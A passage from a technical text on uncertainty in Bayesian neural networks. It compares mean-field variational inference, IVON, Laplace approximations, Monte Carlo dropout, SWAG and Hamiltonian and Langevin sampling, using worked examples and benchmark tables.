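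| Initial standard deviation of each weight | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.04 | 86.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.002 | 92.3% | 3.3% |

The network in the first row learned nothing. It guessed among ten classes at about 10% confidence, so its calibration error was the lowest in the table. The network in the last row came close to the best accuracy, but its initial distribution was so narrow that it behaved more like an ordinary network.

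Many researchers multiply the KL term by a factor β below 1 because this often improves accuracy. In the one-weight example, the solution becomes m = 8/(5 + β) and s² = β/(5 + β). Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the mean from 1.33 to 1.57, closer to the least-squares fit, but reduces the variance of w from 0.167 to 0.020 and the predictive variance at x = 10 from 17.7 to 3.0. This improves the fit but removes most of the uncertainty that motivated the method, and q no longer approximates the posterior under the stated prior.

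One sampled network per training step is often enough, because the noise averages out over many steps, but prediction needs more samples. If a class's probability varies between sampled networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging over 10 networks gives a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over 64 reduces it to 0.025 but requires 64 runs of the network for every input. When Shen and colleagues trained language models of the 2019 GPT-2 design, averaging improved the predictions only with more than 8 samples.

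### Underfitting and collapse to the prior

A variational network can fail by fitting the data badly, because the noise in the weights blurs what the network can represent and the KL term draws the means towards zero. When this happens, the training loss is well above that of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Shen and colleagues found a mild case when they trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with Bayes by Backprop. It was slightly less accurate than with ordinary training (91.1% against 91.9%) and slightly worse calibrated (an ECE of 5.3% against 4.0%).

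Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that underfitting becomes total in one class of networks. Their theorem covers regression with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, meaning one where f(−a) = −f(a), such as tanh. As the layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The argument for the average prediction of a network with one hidden layer of M units goes as follows:

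1. Because the weights are independent, the average output is a sum over the hidden units of the average outgoing weight times the average activation. In their set-up, the network divides this sum by √M to keep the output at a reasonable size.
2. With an odd activation, a unit's average activation is zero unless its incoming parameters have non-zero means. A unit that helps to fit the data thus needs non-zero means on both sides.
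3. The KL term charges ½m² for every non-zero mean. It follows that the average output for an input x with d values can be no larger than 2(1 + ‖x‖/√d) × KL/√M.
4. The KL divergence of the best approximation stays below a constant at any width. The prior is itself a candidate with a KL divergence of zero, so the best approximation can afford only as large a KL term as its better fit repays, and that gain is limited.
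5. The bound therefore shrinks to zero as M grows, and zero is the prior's average output.

In a test with two data points, at −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within roughly 0.01 of zero. The exact posterior, by contrast, still fits the data as the width grows.

The bounds are too loose to guarantee a collapse at the widths people normally use, and the theorem doesn't hold for ReLU, which is not an odd function. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do learn, but in their experiments on real and synthetic data, wider networks fitted worse with both activation functions. They suggest that reducing the weight on the KL term may help in practice because it offsets this excessive regularisation.

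Collapse can also affect only part of a network, which Trippe and Turner described in 2017 as over-pruning. The outgoing weights of many hidden units concentrate at zero, so the units no longer affect the output, and their incoming weights return to the prior without worsening the fit. We can detect this by counting the weights whose mean and variance match the prior's. The problem gets worse as the network grows, and a smaller model often performs better.

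### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Other failures don't show up in the training loss. If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, the predictions should be less certain in the gap than at the clusters. Foong and colleagues proved that a mean-field ReLU network with one hidden layer often can't represent this. Suppose two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs, the output variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it can't exceed 0.02 in the gap.

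Part of the proof is easy to follow. If we hold the first layer's weights fixed, the variance of the output is

Σ_i Var(w_i) × ReLU(a_i)² + Var(b),

where w_i is the outgoing weight of hidden unit i, a_i is the unit's input and b is the final offset. Each a_i is a linear function of the network's input, so every term in the sum is convex, and a convex function can't be higher in the middle of a line than at both ends. In the exact posterior, the weights are correlated. The correlations add negative terms that can cancel the variance at the clusters and leave it high between them. The mean-field approximation removes those terms, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't solve the problem.

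Foong and colleagues confirmed that the approximation causes the problem by comparing it with two references for the exact posterior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process, which gives the exact answer for an infinitely wide network. The two references agreed closely, and both were much less certain in the gap between two clusters of data than near the clusters. The mean-field network was as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

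Foong and colleagues also proved that in networks with two hidden layers, some mean-field distribution can match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as we like. But training did not find such distributions in their tests. The standard deviation in the gap was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a distribution that had the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the objective itself is part of the problem.

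*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a 2022 reply, gives more favorable evidence about depth. It shows a three-layer mean-field network with clearly raised uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. Depth may therefore reduce the problem on some data, but neither work showed that it restores the full uncertainty of the exact posterior.

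The error can hurt performance when a system uses its uncertainty to choose which data to label. Foong and colleagues tested this on measurements of naval propulsion plants, where each example has 14 input values. They started with 5 labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the example with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, scaled so that always predicting the average gives about 1.

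| Method | Hidden layers | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field network | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian process | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field network | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In the Gaussian process rows, which use the infinite-width version of each network, accurate uncertainty cut the error by about two thirds. The mean-field network with one hidden layer did far worse than random selection because it never chose examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, where it was wrongly confident. With four layers, it did no better than random selection.

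### IVON and variational training at scale

By the early 2020s, many researchers doubted that variational inference could train large networks without losing accuracy. IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, is the strongest reply so far among the methods described here. It minimises the same objective with independent Gaussians but updates them differently. For each weight, it keeps a running estimate h of the curvature of the average NLL, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its mean. It then sets the variance to

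s² = 1 / (λ(h + δ)),

where λ is usually the number of training examples and δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior. In the one-weight example, λ is 2, the curvature of the average NLL is 2.5 and δ is 0.5, so s² is again 1/6. A weight that strongly affects the loss gets a small variance, and a weight that hardly matters gets a large one.

IVON estimates the curvature without an extra pass through the network. At each step it samples a weight w, computes the gradient as usual, and multiplies it by (w − m)/s². If the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be positive when w is above m and negative when it is below, so the product is positive on average. Single estimates can still be negative, so a correction term keeps h + δ above zero. IVON then divides the gradient by h + δ to update the mean, much as the optimiser Adam scales its steps by the size of recent gradients.

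On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with IVON to 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 2.2%, compared with 76.6% and 3.8% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for such networks. They also trained a GPT-2 model with 773 million parameters, which reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both models are far larger than the networks on which variational methods had previously struggled, though small by the standards of 2026.

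The next table compares methods on the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. A deep ensemble here is five networks trained separately with SGD.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4% |
| Five IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 2.9% |

A fitted temperature might close much of the ECE gap between SGD and IVON, but it would not close the accuracy gap. The deep ensemble had a better NLL than a single IVON network, but took about five times as much compute to train. IVON distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 86.7% for SGD. Two other Bayesian methods scored within half a point of IVON, so the advantage over SGD on unfamiliar images is not specific to IVON.

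Most of the improvement in calibration comes from averaging many sampled networks. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network trained with IVON had an ECE of 15.2% when it used only the mean weights, worse than the 11.3% for SGD. Averaging 64 samples reduced it to 2.1%. This averaging takes extra computation at prediction time, while the claim that IVON needs nearly the same computation as Adam refers only to training. Training the two GPT-2 models with reported timings took 19% and 23% longer with IVON than with AdamW, although the small CIFAR-10 network took no longer. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still lists significant overhead in both training and prediction as a drawback of variational inference.

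All these results come from IVON's developers. They also report that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a standard component of many image networks, and that they used a different form of normalisation for ResNet-50.

IVON still has the limits of the mean-field approximation. It treats the weights as independent, so the bound on uncertainty between clusters applies to any ReLU network with one hidden layer trained with IVON. Shen and colleagues plot one example in which IVON shows more uncertainty between clusters, but a single plot can't establish how often this happens. Better evidence comes from a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched a reference posterior computed using a large amount of computation. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks, but the winning entry combined five separately trained IVON networks, so its success may be due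 as much to covering several modes as to the quality of each Gaussian.

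## Adding Bayesian uncertainty to an ordinarily trained network

Variational inference needs its own training run, but most developers who want uncertainty estimates already have a trained network. The Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG start from ordinary training. Each builds a distribution over weights from the solution that training found, then averages the network's predictions over that distribution.

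### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's method from 1992 replaces the posterior with a Gaussian whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the modern version:

1. Train the network as usual, with weight decay. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior, so training ends at a peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, at the trained weights.
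3. Invert this matrix to get the covariance of a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Where the loss rises steeply, the variance is small.
4. Tune the prior variance, usually on held-out data, and update the covariance.
5. Average the predictions over the Gaussian.

The one-weight model from the previous section had a loss of 3(w − 4/3)² plus a constant, which has a second derivative of 6. The method therefore gives a Gaussian with mean 4/3 and variance 1/6, which is exactly the posterior. A network's loss is roughly quadratic only near the optimum, so the Gaussian can differ greatly from the posterior elsewhere.

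In a classifier, the curvature also depends on how confident the network is on its training data. Suppose a binary classifier has a single uncertain weight in its last layer. A training photograph with feature value f and predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)f² to the curvature. With 100 photographs, each with f = 1 and p = 0.9, this comes to 9. A prior variance of 1 adds another 1, so the variance of the weight is 1/10. If training had continued until p = 0.999, the photographs would add only 0.1, and the variance would be 0.91, close to the prior variance of 1. Many networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the choice of prior variance in step 4 can largely determine the result.

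Developers can also choose the prior variance without held-out data, by maximising p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The Gaussian gives a simple estimate of it. With d weights and a covariance matrix Σ,

p(D) ≈ exp(−loss) × (2π)^(d/2) × √det Σ,

where the loss includes the full negative logarithm of the prior.

### Reducing the size of the curvature matrix

A network with a million weights has about 5 × 10^11 distinct second derivatives, one for each pair of weights. At four bytes each, they would fill two terabytes, and inverting the matrix they form would take about 10^18 operations. Practical versions therefore keep only part of the matrix. In the table, the million weights connect 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, and the last layer connects 1,000 features to ten classes.

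| Version | What it keeps | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every pair of weights | 500 billion |
| Diagonal | The curvature of each weight on its own | 1 million |
| Kronecker-factored (KFAC) | Pairs within the same layer, in compressed form | 1 million |
| Last-layer | Every pair within the last layer, with all other weights fixed | 50 million |

KFAC saves space by treating each entry as a product of two numbers, one measuring how the inputs to the two weights vary together and the other measuring how the loss gradients at their outputs vary together. It then stores only one small matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients.

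The exact Hessian of a network can also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Most versions therefore replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. The two matrices are identical for the last layer, because the logits are a linear function of that layer's weights.

Daxberger and colleagues compared the diagonal, KFAC and full-matrix versions on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 89.4%, 89.9% and 89.8% respectively. They conclude that KFAC performs similarly to the full matrix in about half the prediction time. For flagging unfamiliar images, however, the AUROC was 83.2% with the diagonal version, 83.6% with KFAC and 87.6% with the full matrix, so most of the improvement over the diagonal version came from correlations that KFAC leaves out.

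Their recommended default applies KFAC to only the last layer of an already trained network. This usually worked better than treating every weight as uncertain, which tended to underfit. But a last-layer method doesn't account for uncertainty in the features. If a bicycle produces the same features as a cat, it gets the same logits with the same variance. Laplace-LoRA, a version for language models, instead estimates uncertainty in a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

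### From uncertain weights to a softer prediction

If only the last layer is uncertain, its Gaussian weights give Gaussian logits. With more layers, the usual approach treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, which again gives Gaussian logits. For two classes, we need only the logit of one class relative to the other. If it has mean μ and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

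1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πv/8))).

With μ = 4 and no variance, the confidence is 0.98. With a variance of 16, the square root is 2.70, so the logit shrinks to 1.48 and the confidence falls to about 0.81. The correction acts like a temperature that varies by input and is higher where the weights leave the logit uncertain.

For two classes, the correction can't change the predicted class because it never changes the sign of μ. With more classes, the same approximation divides each logit by a square root that depends on that logit's variance, so it can change the prediction. If the cat logit of 4 had a variance of 16 while the dog and fox logits of 2 and 1 had none, cat's corrected logit would be 1.48 and the prediction would become "dog".

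This formula needs only one pass through the network. Sampling complete sets of weights takes more computation and can perform poorly when the covariance comes from the Gauss–Newton matrix. A sharp drop in accuracy after sampling is therefore a reason to use the linear approximation or restrict the method to the last layer. If confidence on held-out data falls well below accuracy, the prior variance is probably too large.

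### Overconfidence far from the data

An ordinary ReLU classifier approaches 100% confidence as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in binary classifiers, even if it covers only the last layer.

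Suppose we multiply the input by a growing number α. Once α is large enough, the features grow in proportion to it, and so do the logit's mean and standard deviation, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the mean is 4 and the variance is 16 at α = 1, then at α = 10 they are about 40 and 1,600. The ordinary network's confidence is then almost 1, while the corrected confidence is 0.83, which is also its limit as α grows.

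The limit is not always low. Had the variance at α = 1 been 1 instead of 16, the confidence would have approached 0.998. In general, the theorem bounds it by

1 / (1 + exp(−‖m‖ / √(πλ/8))),

where m contains the average last-layer weights and λ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. A single direction with almost no variance makes this bound nearly useless.

The theorem covers only two classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with more classes. They fed the networks random noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the average confidence on these inputs.

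| Training data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | KFAC Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method worked very well on three datasets but failed on the digits, where its AUROC for telling noise from real digits was only 9.6%. The paper nevertheless concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. The test also favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers tuned the prior variance using unscaled noise images.

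On realistic unfamiliar images, the method changed the confidences more than their ranking. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Confidence also fell on ordinary test images, by 19 to 28 points in the binary tests. For a classifier that told two digits apart, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The predicted classes had not changed, and such a classifier is almost certainly right more than 79% of the time, so it had probably become underconfident.

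The last-layer version also takes very little compute. On CIFAR-10, fitting it took 23 seconds, and classifying the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The KFAC version for all layers took 78 seconds to fit and 151 seconds to classify the same images. Free packages implement the method in both major research frameworks, PyTorch (Daxberger and colleagues) and JAX (*laplax*, 2025).

### Monte Carlo dropout

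Many networks train with dropout so that they can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally stop switching off units after training and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. Run each new input through the network T times, switching off a different random set of units each time.
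3. Average the T sets of softmax probabilities to get the prediction.
4. Use the differences between the passes as a measure of the uncertainty in the weights.

The method needs no extra training or storage, but T passes take T times as much computation as one. The passes can run in parallel, so they need not take longer if enough hardware is available.

The justification is that dropout training already resembles variational inference. Switching off a unit sets its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout defines a distribution q over weight matrices in which each unit's outgoing weights either keep their trained values or are all zero. Dropout training estimates the expected NLL term of the variational loss with one random dropout pattern per training example. Gal and Ghahramani show that weight decay approximates the other term, the divergence of q from the prior. The distribution q approximates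 the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks Gaussian processes in layers.

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. A layer without dropout has only one possible set of weights, so the method represents no uncertainty about that layer.

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict levels far beyond the measured period. An ordinary ReLU network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still absurd, but it varied widely from one pass to the next. For a similar network with tanh units, the researchers drew a band of eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible. So the same data gave quite different amounts of uncertainty depending on the activation function.

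### Why the dropout spread may not shrink

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout measures something other than uncertainty about the weights, because its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. In the one-weight model, the spread grows with more data. Suppose dropout sets the weight to zero 10% of the time, and we train on n copies of the two data points. With the same prior as before, the variational loss is lowest when the trained weight is 8n/(5n + 1). The weight's variance under dropout is 0.9 × 0.1 times the square of that value.

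| Copies of the data | Variance in the exact posterior | Variance under dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The two variances nearly agree at first, but only by chance. With more data, the exact variance falls towards zero, while the dropout variance rises slightly because the trained weight is larger. A single weight is an extreme case, because a large network can spread a prediction over many units so that losing a few hardly matters. Even in a large network, though, the dropout rate does not change with the amount of data.

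Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights are fixed. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but it has a practical consequence for systems that choose their actions by dropout. Their uncertainty is the same whether the data contain some evidence once or a thousand times, so it can't indicate when to stop exploring.

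The main reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the on-off choice for each unit with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. On handwritten digits, as the training set grew, the learned rates fell to zero in the first two layers but changed relatively little in the third hidden layer and the output layer. Accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned dropout.

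This answers the objection that the rate can't respond to data, but it doesn't make the resulting uncertainty accurate. Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how fast the method improves or how close it gets to the exact posterior. The method also leaves the form of q unchanged, so each unit is still either fully present or absent.

With a fixed dropout rate, developers have to choose the amount of uncertainty themselves. According to *Concrete Dropout*, good calibration then requires a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, adds that larger networks need higher rates. If a slight change in the rate hardly affects accuracy on held-out data but changes the spread of predictions a lot, the spread reflects the rate more than the evidence.

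*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) also lists the number of dropout layers as a setting that strongly affects the estimate, and reports that Monte Carlo dropout is consistently weak at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. More recent criticism includes *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025).

### SWAG

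Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of examples. Normally the learning rate decreases until the weights settle. If it stays constant, they keep moving around the optimum. SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced, fits a Gaussian to this movement:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
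2. Continue training with a constant, fairly high learning rate.
3. Save the weights at regular intervals, for example once per pass through the data.
4. Use the average of these snapshots as the mean of the Gaussian and their deviations from it to estimate the covariance.
5. Sample complete sets of weights from the Gaussian, run each resulting network and average the probabilities.

Using only the average of the weights is an older method, stochastic weight averaging, which often generalises better than using the final weights. In an example in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), the average covers the last quarter of training.

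SWAG's covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a low-rank part that records how weights vary together. Suppose three snapshots of two weights are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Each weight varies, but their sum is always 4, so if the network's output depends only on the sum, it is the same for all three snapshots. With separate variances alone, the output would look uncertain. The low-rank part captures the pattern, but 40 snapshots can reveal at most 39 independent patterns, even in a network with a million weights.

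A short calculation shows when the Gaussian resembles the posterior. Near an optimum, take a single weight for which the average loss has curvature h and each gradient carries noise with variance s². With a learning rate of η, a step multiplies the weight's distance from the optimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²s². The variance of the weight stops changing when it equals

ηs² / (h(2 − ηh)),

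which is about ηs²/(2h) for a small learning rate. With N training examples and a weak prior, the posterior variance is about 1/(Nh). Both variances are larger where the loss is flatter, which fits Maddox and colleagues' finding that SWAG approximates the shape of the posterior. But doubling the learning rate roughly doubles SWAG's variance and has no effect on the posterior, so the size of the uncertainty is correct only at one particular learning rate.

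Daxberger and colleagues had to search for the learning rate when they ran SWAG as a baseline. On CIFAR-10 they tried two grids of values and settled on 0.002, partly based on the network's average confidence. The sampled networks are nearly identical if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, the weights leave the region of good solutions and the snapshots lose accuracy.

Batch normalisation may also cause poor accuracy. It stores averages of a network's internal values, which don't match newly sampled weights, so SWAG has to recompute them for every sample. With 40 snapshots and 30 samples, SWAG took almost twice as long to train as an ordinary network and more than ten times as long to make predictions.

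### Describing one solution

All three methods describe the region around a single solution. Laplace and SWAG each use a Gaussian, which has only one peak, at the trained weights for Laplace and the averaged weights for SWAG. Gal and Ghahramani call the dropout distribution "highly multimodal", but each of its peaks is the same trained network with parts switched off. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) illustrates this with two weights, for which dropout allows four settings: both on, both off, or either one on alone. These four peaks would exist whatever the data. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) similarly argues that dropout's forward passes probably describe one mode because they share weights.

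Sampling only small changes to a trained network's weights can hide an important kind of uncertainty. Suppose every cat in the training photographs is sitting on a sofa. One training run might produce a network that recognises cats mainly by their ears, and another might produce one that relies on the sofa. Both fit the data, but they disagree about a dog on a sofa. Small changes to the second network's weights are unlikely to turn it into the first, so its sampled versions may all call the dog a cat.

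Daxberger and colleagues compared these methods to estimate how much they help with unfamiliar images. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, photographs of scenes and CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over the three sets.

| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 92.2% |
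| Last-layer Laplace, version chosen for robustness to shift | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 88.7% |

The paper emphasises that Laplace did better than SWAG and variational inference, but Laplace's advantage over the ordinary network is smaller than the variation between training runs. The methods made the network less confident but not noticeably better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. SWAG's result also differs from the one in its original paper, where Maddox and colleagues reported that it performed well against MC dropout, KFAC Laplace and temperature scaling on a range of tasks.

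Daxberger and colleagues left MC dropout out of their own tests because earlier studies had found it weaker. They cite an AUROC of 81.9% for dropout at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, against 91.9% for last-layer Laplace. This gap is poor evidence against dropout, because the dropout figure comes from another study with a different network, and their own network scored 91.8% without any Bayesian method.

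The results for calibration are better. On five datasets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new customers, last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the uncorrected network. It was about as well calibrated as temperature scaling, which is simpler and uses the same held-out data. The stronger reason to prefer Laplace is how it behaves far from the training data, where a fixed temperature doesn't help.

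Daxberger and colleagues argue that covering only one mode may matter less than it seems, because even small weight changes can alter a network's predictions in complicated ways. But in the CIFAR-10 comparison, five separately trained networks together reached an AUROC of 94.0%, higher than any method in the table. Developers can combine this approach with Laplace or SWAG by fitting a Gaussian around each of several trained networks.

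## Sampling the posterior to check the approximations

Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, dropout and SWAG each assume a simple shape for the posterior. We need samples from the posterior itself to find out how much error this causes. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce them by drawing a sequence of weight settings, each depending only on the one before. The distribution of these settings gradually approaches the posterior. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the most relevant of these methods need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they avoid computing the intractable p(D) in Bayes' rule.

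### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height at w is U(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w), so low ground has high posterior probability. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum m for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size Δ. Each one changes the momentum by −½Δ times the slope, moves the weights by Δm, and changes the momentum by −½Δ times the new slope.
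3. Compare the total energy, U(w) + ½‖m‖², before and after. Accept the new weights with probability exp(before − after), or always if the energy fell.
4. Record the new weights, or the old ones again after a rejection.

In the one-weight model, U(w) is 3(w − 4/3)² plus a constant. Suppose w starts at 1 with a momentum of 0.5, and the step size Δ is 0.2. After three steps, w is 1.51 and the momentum is 0.83. The energy has fallen from 0.458 to 0.444, so we accept the move. If it had risen by 0.1, we would have accepted the move with a probability of 90%.

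A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and every proposed move would be accepted. Step 3 corrects for the error from using finite steps, so in the long run the samples follow the true posterior, whatever its shape. This makes HMC the closest method to exact inference for a neural network. The momentum also moves the weights a long way in each round, whereas a simpler sampler would wander at random. But every small step requires the gradient over the whole training set, and no test can prove that a chain has run long enough.

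### Langevin sampling

Gillis and Trappenberg credit Welling and Teh with the cheap alternative, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in 2011. It adds noise to ordinary training:

w ← w − ε × g + √(2ε) × noise,

where ε is the step size, g is the slope of U estimated from a small batch of examples and scaled up to the full dataset, and the noise is standard Gaussian. Without the noise, the weights would settle near an optimum. With it, they keep moving, and for very small steps they visit each region about as often as the posterior requires.

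SGLD has no acceptance step, so its errors remain in the samples. If we run it on the one-weight model with one randomly chosen data point per batch, the variance of w settles at 1/(6 − 22.5ε). The correct value is 1/6, or 0.167. With ε = 0.01 we get 0.173, but with ε = 0.1 we get 0.267, which is 60% too large. Later versions add momentum, or repeatedly lower the step size and save a sample each time it is smallest.

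### A near-exact reference

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks like those used in practice, to get a reference for checking methods that need less computation. They used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a recurrent network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They left out data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the training examples depend on one another.

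On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 small steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Every step used all 40,960 training images. Three chains produced 720 samples after the first 50 rounds of each were discarded. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 passes for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.

The table compares the resulting predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

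| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

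The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as a non-Bayesian method, was about as close to the reference as SGLD and much closer than mean-field variational inference. It agreed with the reference on 91.5% of images, not far below the 94% on which HMC chains agree with each other. HMC also had the best accuracy and likelihood on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews.

The calibration results are less favourable to exact inference. The single network had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), and the other methods were comparable to each other. On CIFAR-10, HMC was underconfident, and the deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated. Mean-field variational inference was also the furthest from HMC of the methods that average several networks, so a method can approximate the posterior badly and still be well calibrated.

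HMC also did little to help flag unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 85.7% against CIFAR-100 and 88.1% against house numbers, while the ensemble's was 85.3% on both. The Mahalanobis score, which needs only one network, had reported AUROCs of 88.2% and 99.1%.

To check whether the reference itself is accurate, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance within each chain with the variance across all chains. The two were close for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, so one chain captured nearly the same range of predictions as three. But some individual weights differed greatly between chains, because the chains had explored different parts of weight space that yield similar predictions. The agreement between chains is good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but it doesn't prove that the chains converged.

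### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had questioned whether the posterior was worth approximating at all. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T).

The temperature T here changes the distribution over weights, whereas the temperature in earlier sections divides the logits. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower value gives a narrower "cold posterior", as if we had counted every training example 1/T times and tightened the prior to match. In the one-weight model, T = 0.1 leaves the mean at 1.33 and cuts the variance from 0.167 to 0.017.

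With a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better accuracy and likelihood, and also improved the Brier score and ECE. Even T = 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

When the data come from the assumed model and prior, averaging over the ordinary posterior (T = 1) gives the best expected predictions, so a cold posterior should not do better. Wenzel and colleagues tested small networks on artificial data drawn from the prior and found that T = 1 was best. An advantage for cold posteriors on real data therefore means that something is wrong with the sampler, the likelihood or the prior.

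Wenzel and colleagues used a form of SGLD with momentum, so sampling error could have explained why cold posteriors performed best. However, the sampler passed their accuracy diagnostics and closely matched HMC. Cold posteriors also remained best at every batch size they tried, which is evidence against batch noise as the cause. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough, although they compared it with HMC only on networks with ten units per layer.

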